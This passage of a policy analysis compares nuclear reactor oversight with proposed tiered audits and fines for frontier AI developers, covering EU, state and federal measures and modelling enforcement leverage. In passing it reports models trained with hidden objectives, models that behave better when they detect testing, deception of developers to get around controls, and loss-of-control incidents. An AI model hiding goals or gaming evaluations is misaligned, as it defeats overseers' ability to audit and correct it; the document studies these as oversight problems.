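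At least two resident inspectors are based at every site, for up to five years each, and look at the plant daily, so the audit rate in the models is close to 1. The miss rate m matters most, because even resident inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a reactor. Still, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, praises them for "outstanding catches" of faults at the Oconee, Browns Ferry and Kewaunee plants before those faults could lead to serious events.

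The third difference is the shutdown order, which can cause a plant to lose money beyond the cap on fines. In 1997 the cap was $110,000 per violation per day, and in fiscal year 1996 the NRC fined 28 plants a total of $3.7 million. By the NRC's estimates, a single idle reactor would lose as much as that total in 12 to 15 days.

Until 1997 the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after control room staff were caught sleeping. More often an owner shut its own reactor, usually after heavy NRC involvement, and the NRC then refused to let it restart. Officials have to justify stopping a running reactor, but once it has stopped, the owner has to satisfy them before restarting and loses money each day until it does. At Salem, the NRC listed 43 deficiencies to fix before restart. Of these, 38 had existed while the reactor was running,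 so the threat of a shutdown evidently hadn't been enough to get them fixed.

A shutdown isn't permanent, unlike placement in the top tier of Greenberg's scheme, but a mistaken one would still be very expensive, which may explain why officials hesitate to order it. A regulator that is reluctant to stop a plant has a weaker threat than the law suggests.

The NRC bills plants for inspectors' time, so operators pay for the extra inspections when a reactor is in a higher column. This is also a direct listing cost S, although it is probably small compared with the cost of an outage.

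### Davis-Besse

In early 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. Leaks from cracked tubes had corroded the metal, which is one of the main barriers against a release of radiation. GAO (2004) called it the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The new oversight process had been running for almost two years by then, and a member of Congress noted at a later U.S. House hearing that inspectors had rated every aspect of the plant's performance green.

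More inspections of the same kind might not have changed that rating. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but didn't recognise their importance or fully pass on what they knew. The NRC had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspecting tubes for cracks. The plant was in the wrong tier because the information that should have moved it never led to a finding.

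In the models, this corresponds to a miss rate close to 1 for one particular fault, so even the threat of a shutdown gives an operator little reason to fix it. Sorting plants into tiers can make this worse, because regulators look less closely at plants with clean records.

The NRC objected in its reply (2004) that GAO's draft lacked balance, and it rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, those to find better ways of spotting safety problems early and to write guidance on when to shut a plant down.

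After the discovery, a special NRC panel took over Davis-Besse's oversight and judged when it was fit to restart. The reactor stayed shut for about two years, which would have cost roughly $190 million to $235 million based on the NRC's 1997 estimates. It restarted in March 2004. Hauter (2004), writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, complained that it shut down again barely 24 hours later because of faulty valves.

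The NRC also began to look at safety culture, meaning whether a plant's managers and staff put safety first. It had avoided the subject because it regarded management as the owner's business. GAO (2006) reported that NRC officials still needed to test whether the changes could identify a declining plant before a serious event.

### Do the tiers predict trouble?

The best evidence that inspections can predict trouble comes from minor findings. Inspectors label many findings with an underlying weakness, such as human error or failure to fix known problems, and a plant that has enough findings with the same label gets a warning called a cross-cutting theme. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) describes a 2020 review of these warnings. Plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave column 1, the tier with the least oversight, within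 a year. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have been a step towards reactor damage.

The first result may be partly circular, because inspectors who know about a theme probably look harder and find more. The second result is harder to explain that way, because such events depend less on inspectors' attention.

The colours give less warning. Between 2015 and 2024 the NRC issued 84 findings above green. About 65% came from faults that became obvious on their own, inspections after events, follow-up of plants' own reports or resident inspectors' yearly samples of past problems. So in many cases a plant probably changed column because something had already gone wrong.

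It is harder to say whether the tiers prevent problems. Events that could have led to reactor damage fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024, and automatic or emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. The average number of findings above green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. But every reactor is in the system, so there are none outside it for comparison, and GAO had already found in 1997 that the industry was improving under the old watch list. The NRC credits better maintenance and modifications to plants, and part of the fall in findings comes from changed security thresholds.

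Inspectors' habits affect the counts too. The number of green findings used to differ widely between the NRC's regions, so two equally good plants could have had different records. The number fell after 2015, partly because the agency trained inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Congress passed a law in 2024 directing the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 the president ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The agency has since made the largest changes in the history of the oversight process.

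In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners stopped counting white findings that a plant identifies itself. In theory, firms are less likely to report their own faults if doing so can move them to a more burdensome tier. NRC staff estimated that plants had identified about 20% of past white findings. Inspectors will still check the repairs. The staff acknowledged that the change could hide a decline in a plant's performance, and that owners already have a duty to look for faults.

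The commissioners also decided that white results no longer accumulate. Under the old rule, three in one performance area put a reactor in column 3. No reactor had moved up that way since 2015, so the change will have little immediate effect on the number of reactors in each column. But a plant with two white results now has less reason to avoid a third.

In March 2026, NRC commissioners approved a 38% cut in baseline inspection hours, from 2,012 a year at a typical two-reactor site to about 1,250. Engineering inspections will fall from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58. NRC staff had proposed 175 hours a year, but NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) orders the 175-hour inspection only once every three years. Security inspections will fall by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).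 Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plants will run their own mock attacks by 2028 while the NRC observes. Each site keeps its two resident inspectors.

NRC staff justified the cuts by citing the industry's improved record and the few findings some inspections produced per hour. The second argument is risky, because inspections that deter carelessness will also find little. The staff recognised that inspections have value even when they find nothing, but they had no measure of deterrence to weigh against the inspection hours. They also recommended spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse.

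The cuts could also weaken the early warnings. The NRC has raised the threshold for recording a minor finding, so inspectors will document fewer of them, and themes depend on counting minor findings.

The commissioners have asked for an overall assessment of the changes, targeted for December 2028, and allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Because the cuts apply to every reactor, the assessment will have to rely mainly on comparisons over time. Serious faults can also take years to appear, and with only 95 reactors, a few years without serious problems would be weak evidence that the discontinued inspections weren't needed.

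## Rules, audits and fines for frontier AI developers in 2026

No frontier developer has resident inspectors like the NRC's. The European Union and California both impose legal duties on frontier developers, with large fines in the EU and small ones in California. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House relies on agreements with the companies, while members of Congress promote three competing bills. None of these measures would create a watch list, but several contain parts of one.

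### Europe's fines

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, inform businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses *systemic risk*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

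A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, send the regulator a report on each new model and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, and if those don't show whether a provider complies, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A warning from a panel of independent scientists can also lead to an evaluation. The Act doesn't require more evaluations for companies with a poor record.

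Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in sales the cap is €3 billion. A developer that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing faces a cap of €15 million. The Act sets no higher cap for repeat violations, though the Commission considers how serious a violation was and how long it lasted when setting a fine. It can also make a provider restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is unclear how readily it will use them.

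The Commission warned in 2025 that companies outside the code may face more requests for information and for access to their models. In effect, a company picks its own tier by signing or not signing. This gives the Commission little leverage to enforce the rules, because a signatory that breaks them doesn't automatically lose the lighter treatment.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts most duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any major change to it within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally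 within 15 days.

The law doesn't require audits, so the attorney general, who enforces it, would usually have to learn of a violation from published documents, incident reports or an employee, whom the law protects against retaliation. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, even for repeat violations.

A large developer must by law follow its own framework, so breaking a promise that used to be voluntary can now lead to a fine. But a company can lower its compliance cost by promising less. A regulator that put developers on a watch list for breaking their own frameworks would give them another reason to write vague ones.

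Incident reports will also leave out many near misses. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Under California's definition, a developer that loses control of a model for a day may have nothing to report if no one is hurt. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, treat near misses as one of their best warnings.

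New York's RAISE Act, as amended, resembles the California law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect their disclosures and publish an annual report. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature first passed capped these fines at $10 million and $30 million.

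| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can check | AI Office, or experts it appoints | No inspectors; attorney general enforces | New state office collects disclosures; attorney general enforces |
| What prompts a closer look | Inadequate documents, or a warning from the scientific panel | Nothing set in the law | Nothing tied to a developer's record |
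| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| Higher cap for repeat violations | No | No | Yes, $3 million |

New York's higher cap on fines for later violations is a weak form of Harrington's stricter tier. It raises the possible fine for a second offence, but it doesn't make the state more likely to discover one, and a developer can't return to the lower cap by passing an audit. Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law, SB 315.

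### Agreements with the White House

The federal government has been checking models without a statute. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI evaluator, announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House and several of these companies reviewed a draft framework for vetting models before release. The framework was voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it.

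What followed may not have been voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal regulation, writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria."

For a company racing its rivals, a delayed release could easily cost more than any fine in the state laws. Delay is therefore a plausible listing cost S, and the government already seems able to impose it. But a listing cost deters violations only if developers know what leads to it. If officials hold up models for reasons they don't publish, a developer can't tell whether a clean record would have spared it the delay. A clean record also gives no protection if officials hold up every powerful model.

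In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord with four safety commitments, and in December they agreed on deadlines. The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December 2026 each company will hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of independent board members should have met by then to review compliance.

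The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Even so, the accord may soon place outside auditors at most leading American developers at the same time, which no law has done.

### Tiers by size in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the bill with explicit tiers, which sort developers by size. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The next table describes the July version and is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

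| Tier | Which companies | What the tier adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | A public safety framework, a yearly outside audit, and reports of catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
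| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | A licensed verifier that assesses the company continuously |

Neither a violation nor years of good behaviour changes a company's tier. Within a tier, auditing is flat, with an audit every year. If those audits caught every violation, and the fine exceeded what the violation saved, the regulator wouldn't need enforcement leverage.

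The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The framework must meet minimum requirements that a new Commerce Department official would set, which limits how far a company can lower its compliance cost by promising less. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. A developer that knows roughly when the audit is coming can improve its compliance just beforehand, as participants in the tax experiments did when they knew their turn was near.

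Verifiers of very large developers have the harder task of judging whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about this. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

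The bill gives verifiers a strong reason not to miss problems. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it checked turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This should lower the miss rate, but it should also raise the false-positive rate, because verifiers can protect their licences by reporting even doubtful weaknesses.

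Fines run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost up to $365 million. Because the cap grows with time, it works somewhat like an audit that covers earlier years, since a violation found late costs more than one found early. But the government must prove when the violation began, which is easier for a test that a company never ran than for a safeguard that slowly stopped working.

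If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. Verifiers would have 72 hours to refer such a model to the Secretary. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The NRC has a similar power to shut a reactor, but here too the trigger would be a present danger, not a developer's record.

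LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revision, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier AI audits and incident reports, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

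### Licences and resident evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking, as under the FRONTIER Act. The cap on fines matters less under licensing, because the regulator can refuse approval and the company loses sales for every week it waits. But officials who can only block or approve a valuable product may hesitate to block it over a minor failing, so they would still need smaller penalties. The same weakness held back the NRC at Millstone.

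The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, Targeted News Service reported. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seem unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully in charge of research.

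As at nuclear plants, compliance would then depend mostly on what the resident evaluators notice, and Davis-Besse showed how much inspectors can miss.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would introduce civil penalties and emergency powers while leaving states free to go further. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Caps on fines don't limit damages, but courts award damages only after someone has been hurt. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the bill's biggest problem, because most measures would start only after 18 months.

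### Examinations for cause

ARI's proposal comes closest to linking scrutiny to conduct. It covers only companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would continuously check whether each company follows its published framework and whether that framework meets federal standards. A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks, would examine safety practices, and other staff would test the models.

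The regulator could also order a *for-cause examination*, an extra one prompted by a sign of trouble, such as a safety incident the company reports or a whistleblower's complaint. A marked difference between two examiners' assessments of the same company might also prompt one. This trigger would be useful to any regulator worried about its miss rate, because disagreement between auditors is one of the few signs of a missed violation that doesn't depend on the company or its staff.

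Companies would also file quarterly figures on how far AI has taken over their own AI research, and report any material change within four business days. If a filing leads to an examination, the findings can tighten the company's later reporting duties. This amounts to a small watch list, where the burden of being listed is paperwork. The list has no stated way off, so a listed developer has no particular reason to pass the next check beyond avoiding the ordinary penalties.

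Examining a company because it reported an incident discourages reporting, much as a burdensome watch list does. The proposal partly addresses this by barring penalties based solely on a truthful disclosure and by protecting companies that correct errors in their filings in good faith, but a company that reports honestly must still undergo the examination.

### Who would do the audits

Public evaluators are small next to the companies they would check. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, many of whom worked on other matters. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American evaluator that became CAISI. The British institute has no legal power to enter a company and depends on developers' consent for access to unreleased models.

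CAISI had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026). That is roughly two a month since the first agreements in 2024, far above the two or three deep audits a year assumed for the ten-developer example. Some evaluations covered unreleased models, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. But CAISI was testing for capabilities that might threaten national security. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the company kept its promises about security, internal use or staff training.

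ARI concludes that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet, so the government would have to do all the examining at first. It expects the volume of work to be the limit, since a government can keep deep expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously in every area of risk. Private firms would take over some of the work only where the government certified that accredited firms had enough capacity. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills and the White House accord, which has a deadline at the end of December, all depend on a market of private verifiers from the start.

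With only about ten developers to audit, private auditors would have trouble staying independent. An auditor with two clients might lose half its income if one left after a critical report. ARI's proposal would collect audit fees in a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer, and rotate auditors periodically. In the final phase, each developer would pick one auditor for each area of risk and the government would assign a second. Using two auditors would help catch lenient ones, but it would take twice as many auditing staff, who are already scarce.

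Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. They also suggest that governments require audits of the developers they buy from. A government could extend this rule by refusing new contracts to developers on a watch list.

### What an audit can detect

The depth of audits matters as much as their number. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much an auditor takes on trust.

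| Level | How the auditor works | When it could be used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Relies largely on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | Now; the best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | Soon; the near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
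| 3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At level 1, an auditor can catch a careless company because it hands over records that show the failure. A company that deliberately withholds a bad test result has a good chance of going undetected. A tiered scheme built on such audits would put careless developers on the watch list and leave deceptive ones in the base tier, with a clean record and fewer audits.

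Deeper access also helps auditors find problems in AI models. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as an ordinary customer can, failed. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits miss problems, but the result supports auditors who insist on more access than customers get. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it appears.

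Model tests and examinations of a company's practices catch different failures. ARI points out that tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an examination can show that the company never ran the tests. A regulator that can afford only one should expect to miss many of the failures the other would have found.

Testers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that OpenAI had given them only days to check some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A thorough audit of a whole company can't fit into the days before a release. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. They would also let each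 finding expire once the assumptions behind it stop being true. This means a clean audit should not take a developer off a watch list permanently, and a major new model might reasonably put it back under closer scrutiny.

### Alleged breaches

Developers have been accused several times of not meeting their commitments, usually after outsiders noticed that a document was late or missing. xAI promised a final safety framework by 10 May 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline, and xAI published the framework that August.

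Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

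In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity, but said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had intended the extra safeguards for models that combined strong hacking skills with an ability to work alone for long periods.

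The dispute was over what OpenAI's framework required, not what the company had done, so a deeper audit wouldn't have settled it. A developer put on a watch list over a case like this would have good grounds to contest it. Clearer rules would reduce the error rate more cheaply than better auditors would.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own safety policy in a few ways, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late, and judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The NRC would probably classify them as green findings, which are too minor to change a plant's column in its Action Matrix.

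More serious allegations are harder to assess. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models." They cited whistleblowers and a series of incidents that summer, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. They accused the companies as a group and made no specific charge against any single developer. Published documents are also least likely to reveal incidents that happen inside a company with an unreleased model.

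## Tiered audits worked out for ten AI developers

Nobody seems to have published a calculation of enforcement leverage for frontier developers. The closest work models either tiers or payoffs, but not both. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated an auditor that checks a company's reports more often after finding a discrepancy. This works like a watch list, but the simulation has no fines or compliance costs, so the company never weighs whether cheating is worthwhile. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, studied benchmark design by simulating six AI providers and a regulator that steps up its interventions gradually, with pauses in between. They didn't test whether the escalation improved compliance. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits for data deletion in which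 a company weighs capped fines, but the company's record doesn't change how the regulator treats it.

Other proposals base their tiers on risk. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) would require external audits every quarter for systems with safety or discrimination risks and once a year for low-risk ones. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from bank regulation, would impose slower releases and more audits on developers whose models were more powerful, more autonomous, more widely used or less thoroughly tested. Neither proposal moves a developer up a tier for breaking a rule or down a tier for passing an audit, so neither creates leverage in Harrington's sense.

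The formulas from the earlier sections can fill the gap, given some idea of what a developer saves by breaking a rule.

### What a violation is worth

A developer that skips a safety test mostly saves time, so c is roughly the revenue it would lose by releasing later. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. Its average monthly revenue rose by about $1.8 billion. If a single new model brought in all of that increase, releasing it a month late would have cost $1.8 billion, or about $60 million a day.

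This is probably near the top of the range, since some of the growth would have come anyway. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit if the company saves the cost of serving the missing customers. Anthropic wouldn't save much, though, because it usually books computing hardware 12 to 18 months ahead.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). When revenue is flat, a new model may mainly keep customers from leaving. If a month's delay lost OpenAI 5% of that month's sales, c would be about $210 million. A regulator would struggle to do better than guesses like these. Even the revenue figure is uncertain from outside, as Mills (2026) showed in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

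The next table uses the higher estimate and gives the largest fine as a multiple of c.

| Largest fine | Violation saves a day ($60 million) | Violation saves three days ($180 million) | Violation saves a month ($1.8 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, $1 million | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| New York, repeat violation, $3 million | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill), violation lasting a year, $365 million | 6 | 2 | 0.2 |
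| EU, 3% of $81 billion, $2.4 billion | 40 | 13 | 1.3 |

The $81 billion is Anthropic's annual revenue at its October pace, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The real EU cap is much lower for now, because the AI Act counts turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be far below a fast-growing developer's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.5 billion. A full year at that rate would put the cap near $185 million, a tenth of what a month's delay costs.

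### Small, large and middling fines

With two audits a year among ten developers, each developer has a 20% chance of being audited. The next table shows the best compliance rate a regulator can achieve with that budget if the firms are identical and the audits are error-free. "Fixed subset" again means always auditing the same few developers.

| Fine cap K | Random audits of all ten | Fixed subset | Two tiers, very patient firms | Two tiers, β = 0.9 |
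| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02c | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.2c | 0% | 0% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5c | 0% | 0% | 32% | 19% |
| c | 0% | 20% | 45% | 29% |
| 2c | 0% | 40% | 63% | 47% |
| 5c | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

California's $1 million cap is about 2% of c for a violation that saves one day. Two tiers can't raise compliance above K/c, which is 2% here, and only firms with almost unlimited patience would reach that. At β = 0.9, compliance is zero. Even if the regulator audits listed firms every year and releases them after every clean audit, a listed firm gains at most K + 0.9K/(1 − 0.9) = 10K by complying, which here is only 0.2c. At this discount factor, two tiers have no effect until the cap reaches a tenth of c.

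Tiers are unnecessary when the cap on fines is well above c. The EU's $2.4 billion cap is 13 times what a three-day shortcut saves, so auditing every developer at the same rate, c/K or about 7%, deters the shortcut with less than one audit a year across all ten developers. Two audits a year are enough under any rule with a cap of at least 5c, provided that the regulator imposes the maximum fine.

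Tiers help most when the cap is a little below c, because auditing a fixed subset then achieves nothing. Even then, at β = 0.9, only about three developers in ten would be complying at any time. That might be tolerable for paperwork but would be a poor result for security or dangerous-capability tests.

### Full compliance through a costly listing

For full compliance, being listed must itself harm the developer. Suppose a violation saves a month and carries a fine of 0.2c, as in the last column of the table for the FRONTIER Act. The regulator audits two of the ten developers a year at random (p1 = 0.2) and every listed developer each year (p2 = 1). A clean audit releases a listed developer with probability u = 0.25, and β is 0.9.

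A base-tier developer complies if c ≤ p1(F + βD), where D is everything it loses by being listed. Substituting the numbers gives

c ≤ 0.2(0.2c + 0.9D), so D has to be at least (5c − 0.2c)/0.9 = 5.33c.

The listing cost per year follows from D = S/(1 − β + βp2u):

S = 5.33c × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 5.33c × 0.325 = 1.73c.

Listed developers must also prefer to comply. Complying saves them the fine of 0.2c and gives them a one-in-four chance of escaping a loss of 5.33c, worth 0.9 × 0.25 × 5.33c = 1.2c today. The total of 1.4c exceeds c, so they comply.

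The fine contributes very little here, since without it S would have to be about 1.8c instead of 1.7c. A state with California's tiny cap on fines could therefore get nearly the same deterrence from listing as a state with a $365 million fine, if it had some way to make listing costly.

Audits of AI companies will make mistakes, though. Suppose they clear half of all violators (m = 0.5) and flag 5% of compliant developers (α = 0.05). A violation then raises the chance of failing an audit by only 0.45, and the condition becomes

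c ≤ 0.2 × 0.45 × (0.2c + 0.9D), so D has to be at least 12.1c.

The denominator of D becomes 0.1 + 0.9(0.25 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.323. S is about 3.9c after subtracting 0.008c for the extra mistaken fines that a listed developer pays.

Mistaken audits also put compliant developers on the list. Each year 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of compliant developers join it, and 0.25 × 0.95 = 24% of those on it leave, so about 4% are listed at any time. With ten developers, a wrongful listing happens about once every ten years and lasts about four years. The regulator needs 2.3 audits a year on average. If a month's delay costs $1.8 billion, the burden on a wrongly listed developer is 3.9c = $7 billion a year, or nearly $30 billion over the whole stay.

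Releasing every developer after one clean audit would shorten such mistakes, but S would then have to be 5.3c with perfect audits and 11.7c with the imperfect ones. A lottery for release would also be hard to defend. A regulator could instead require four clean yearly audits in a row. With perfect audits, this needs an S of about 1.6c, slightly less than the lottery needs. Each failed audit restarts the count, so listed developers have a reason to comply throughout.

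### What could cost that much

The natural candidate is a *release hold*, which stops a listed developer from releasing a new model for a set time. Since c is the value of a month's delay, an S of 1.7c corresponds to a hold of 1.7 months in each year on the list, and an S of 3.9c to nearly four months. If breaking a rule saves three days, the holds shrink to 5 and 12 days a year, which a government might plausibly impose.

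The US government has already restricted models for reasons unrelated to a watch list, which shows that officials can stop a leading developer's product. On 30 June 2026 the Commerce Department ended export limits on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began returning the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

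Lost contracts might also be enough. When Anthropic sued to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting it, its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That is in the range of 1.7c for a month-long shortcut, which is $3.1 billion a year. Defense Department work accounted for hundreds of millions, and most of the feared loss came from other customers, who might treat a blacklisting for national security as more serious than a listing for late safety tests. Anthropic also had an incentive to describe the damage as severe, and its revenue has grown quickly despite the dispute.

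A public listing would hurt a developer by driving away the same customers. At Anthropic's current size, losing about 4% of its sales would cost it $3.1 billion a year, and losing 9% would cost $7 billion. But companies that have built their products around one developer's model can't easily leave, so a listing would hurt a developer least in the markets where its customers depend on it most. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor whose customers find it hard to switch. In its example, making it easier to switch lowers the chance of harm from 0.37 to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero.

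Resident auditors cost a company too little to be the main burden of being listed. Even if they took up all the time of 100 engineers who each cost the company $1 million a year, the listing would cost $100 million, which only covers a violation worth about a day. Resident auditors are mainly useful for making p2 equal to 1 and catching more of what goes wrong.

### When several developers break the rule together

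The regulator has so far had enough audits for every developer on the list. But developers could well fail together, since they copy one another's methods and face the same deadlines. Mehta points out that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) found at one developer may work on similar systems elsewhere before anyone fixes it. One discovery could therefore put several developers on the list at once.

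Suppose the regulator can do three audits a year and has set S at 3.9c to leave a margin, even though audits are error-free. D is then 12c, so developers off the list comply as long as their chance of an audit is at least 1/(0.2 + 0.9 × 12) = 9%. The regulator audits every listed developer first and uses the remaining audits on the others.

| Developers on the list | Audits left for the others | Chance of an audit for each of the others | Do the others comply? |
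| --- | --- | --- | --- |
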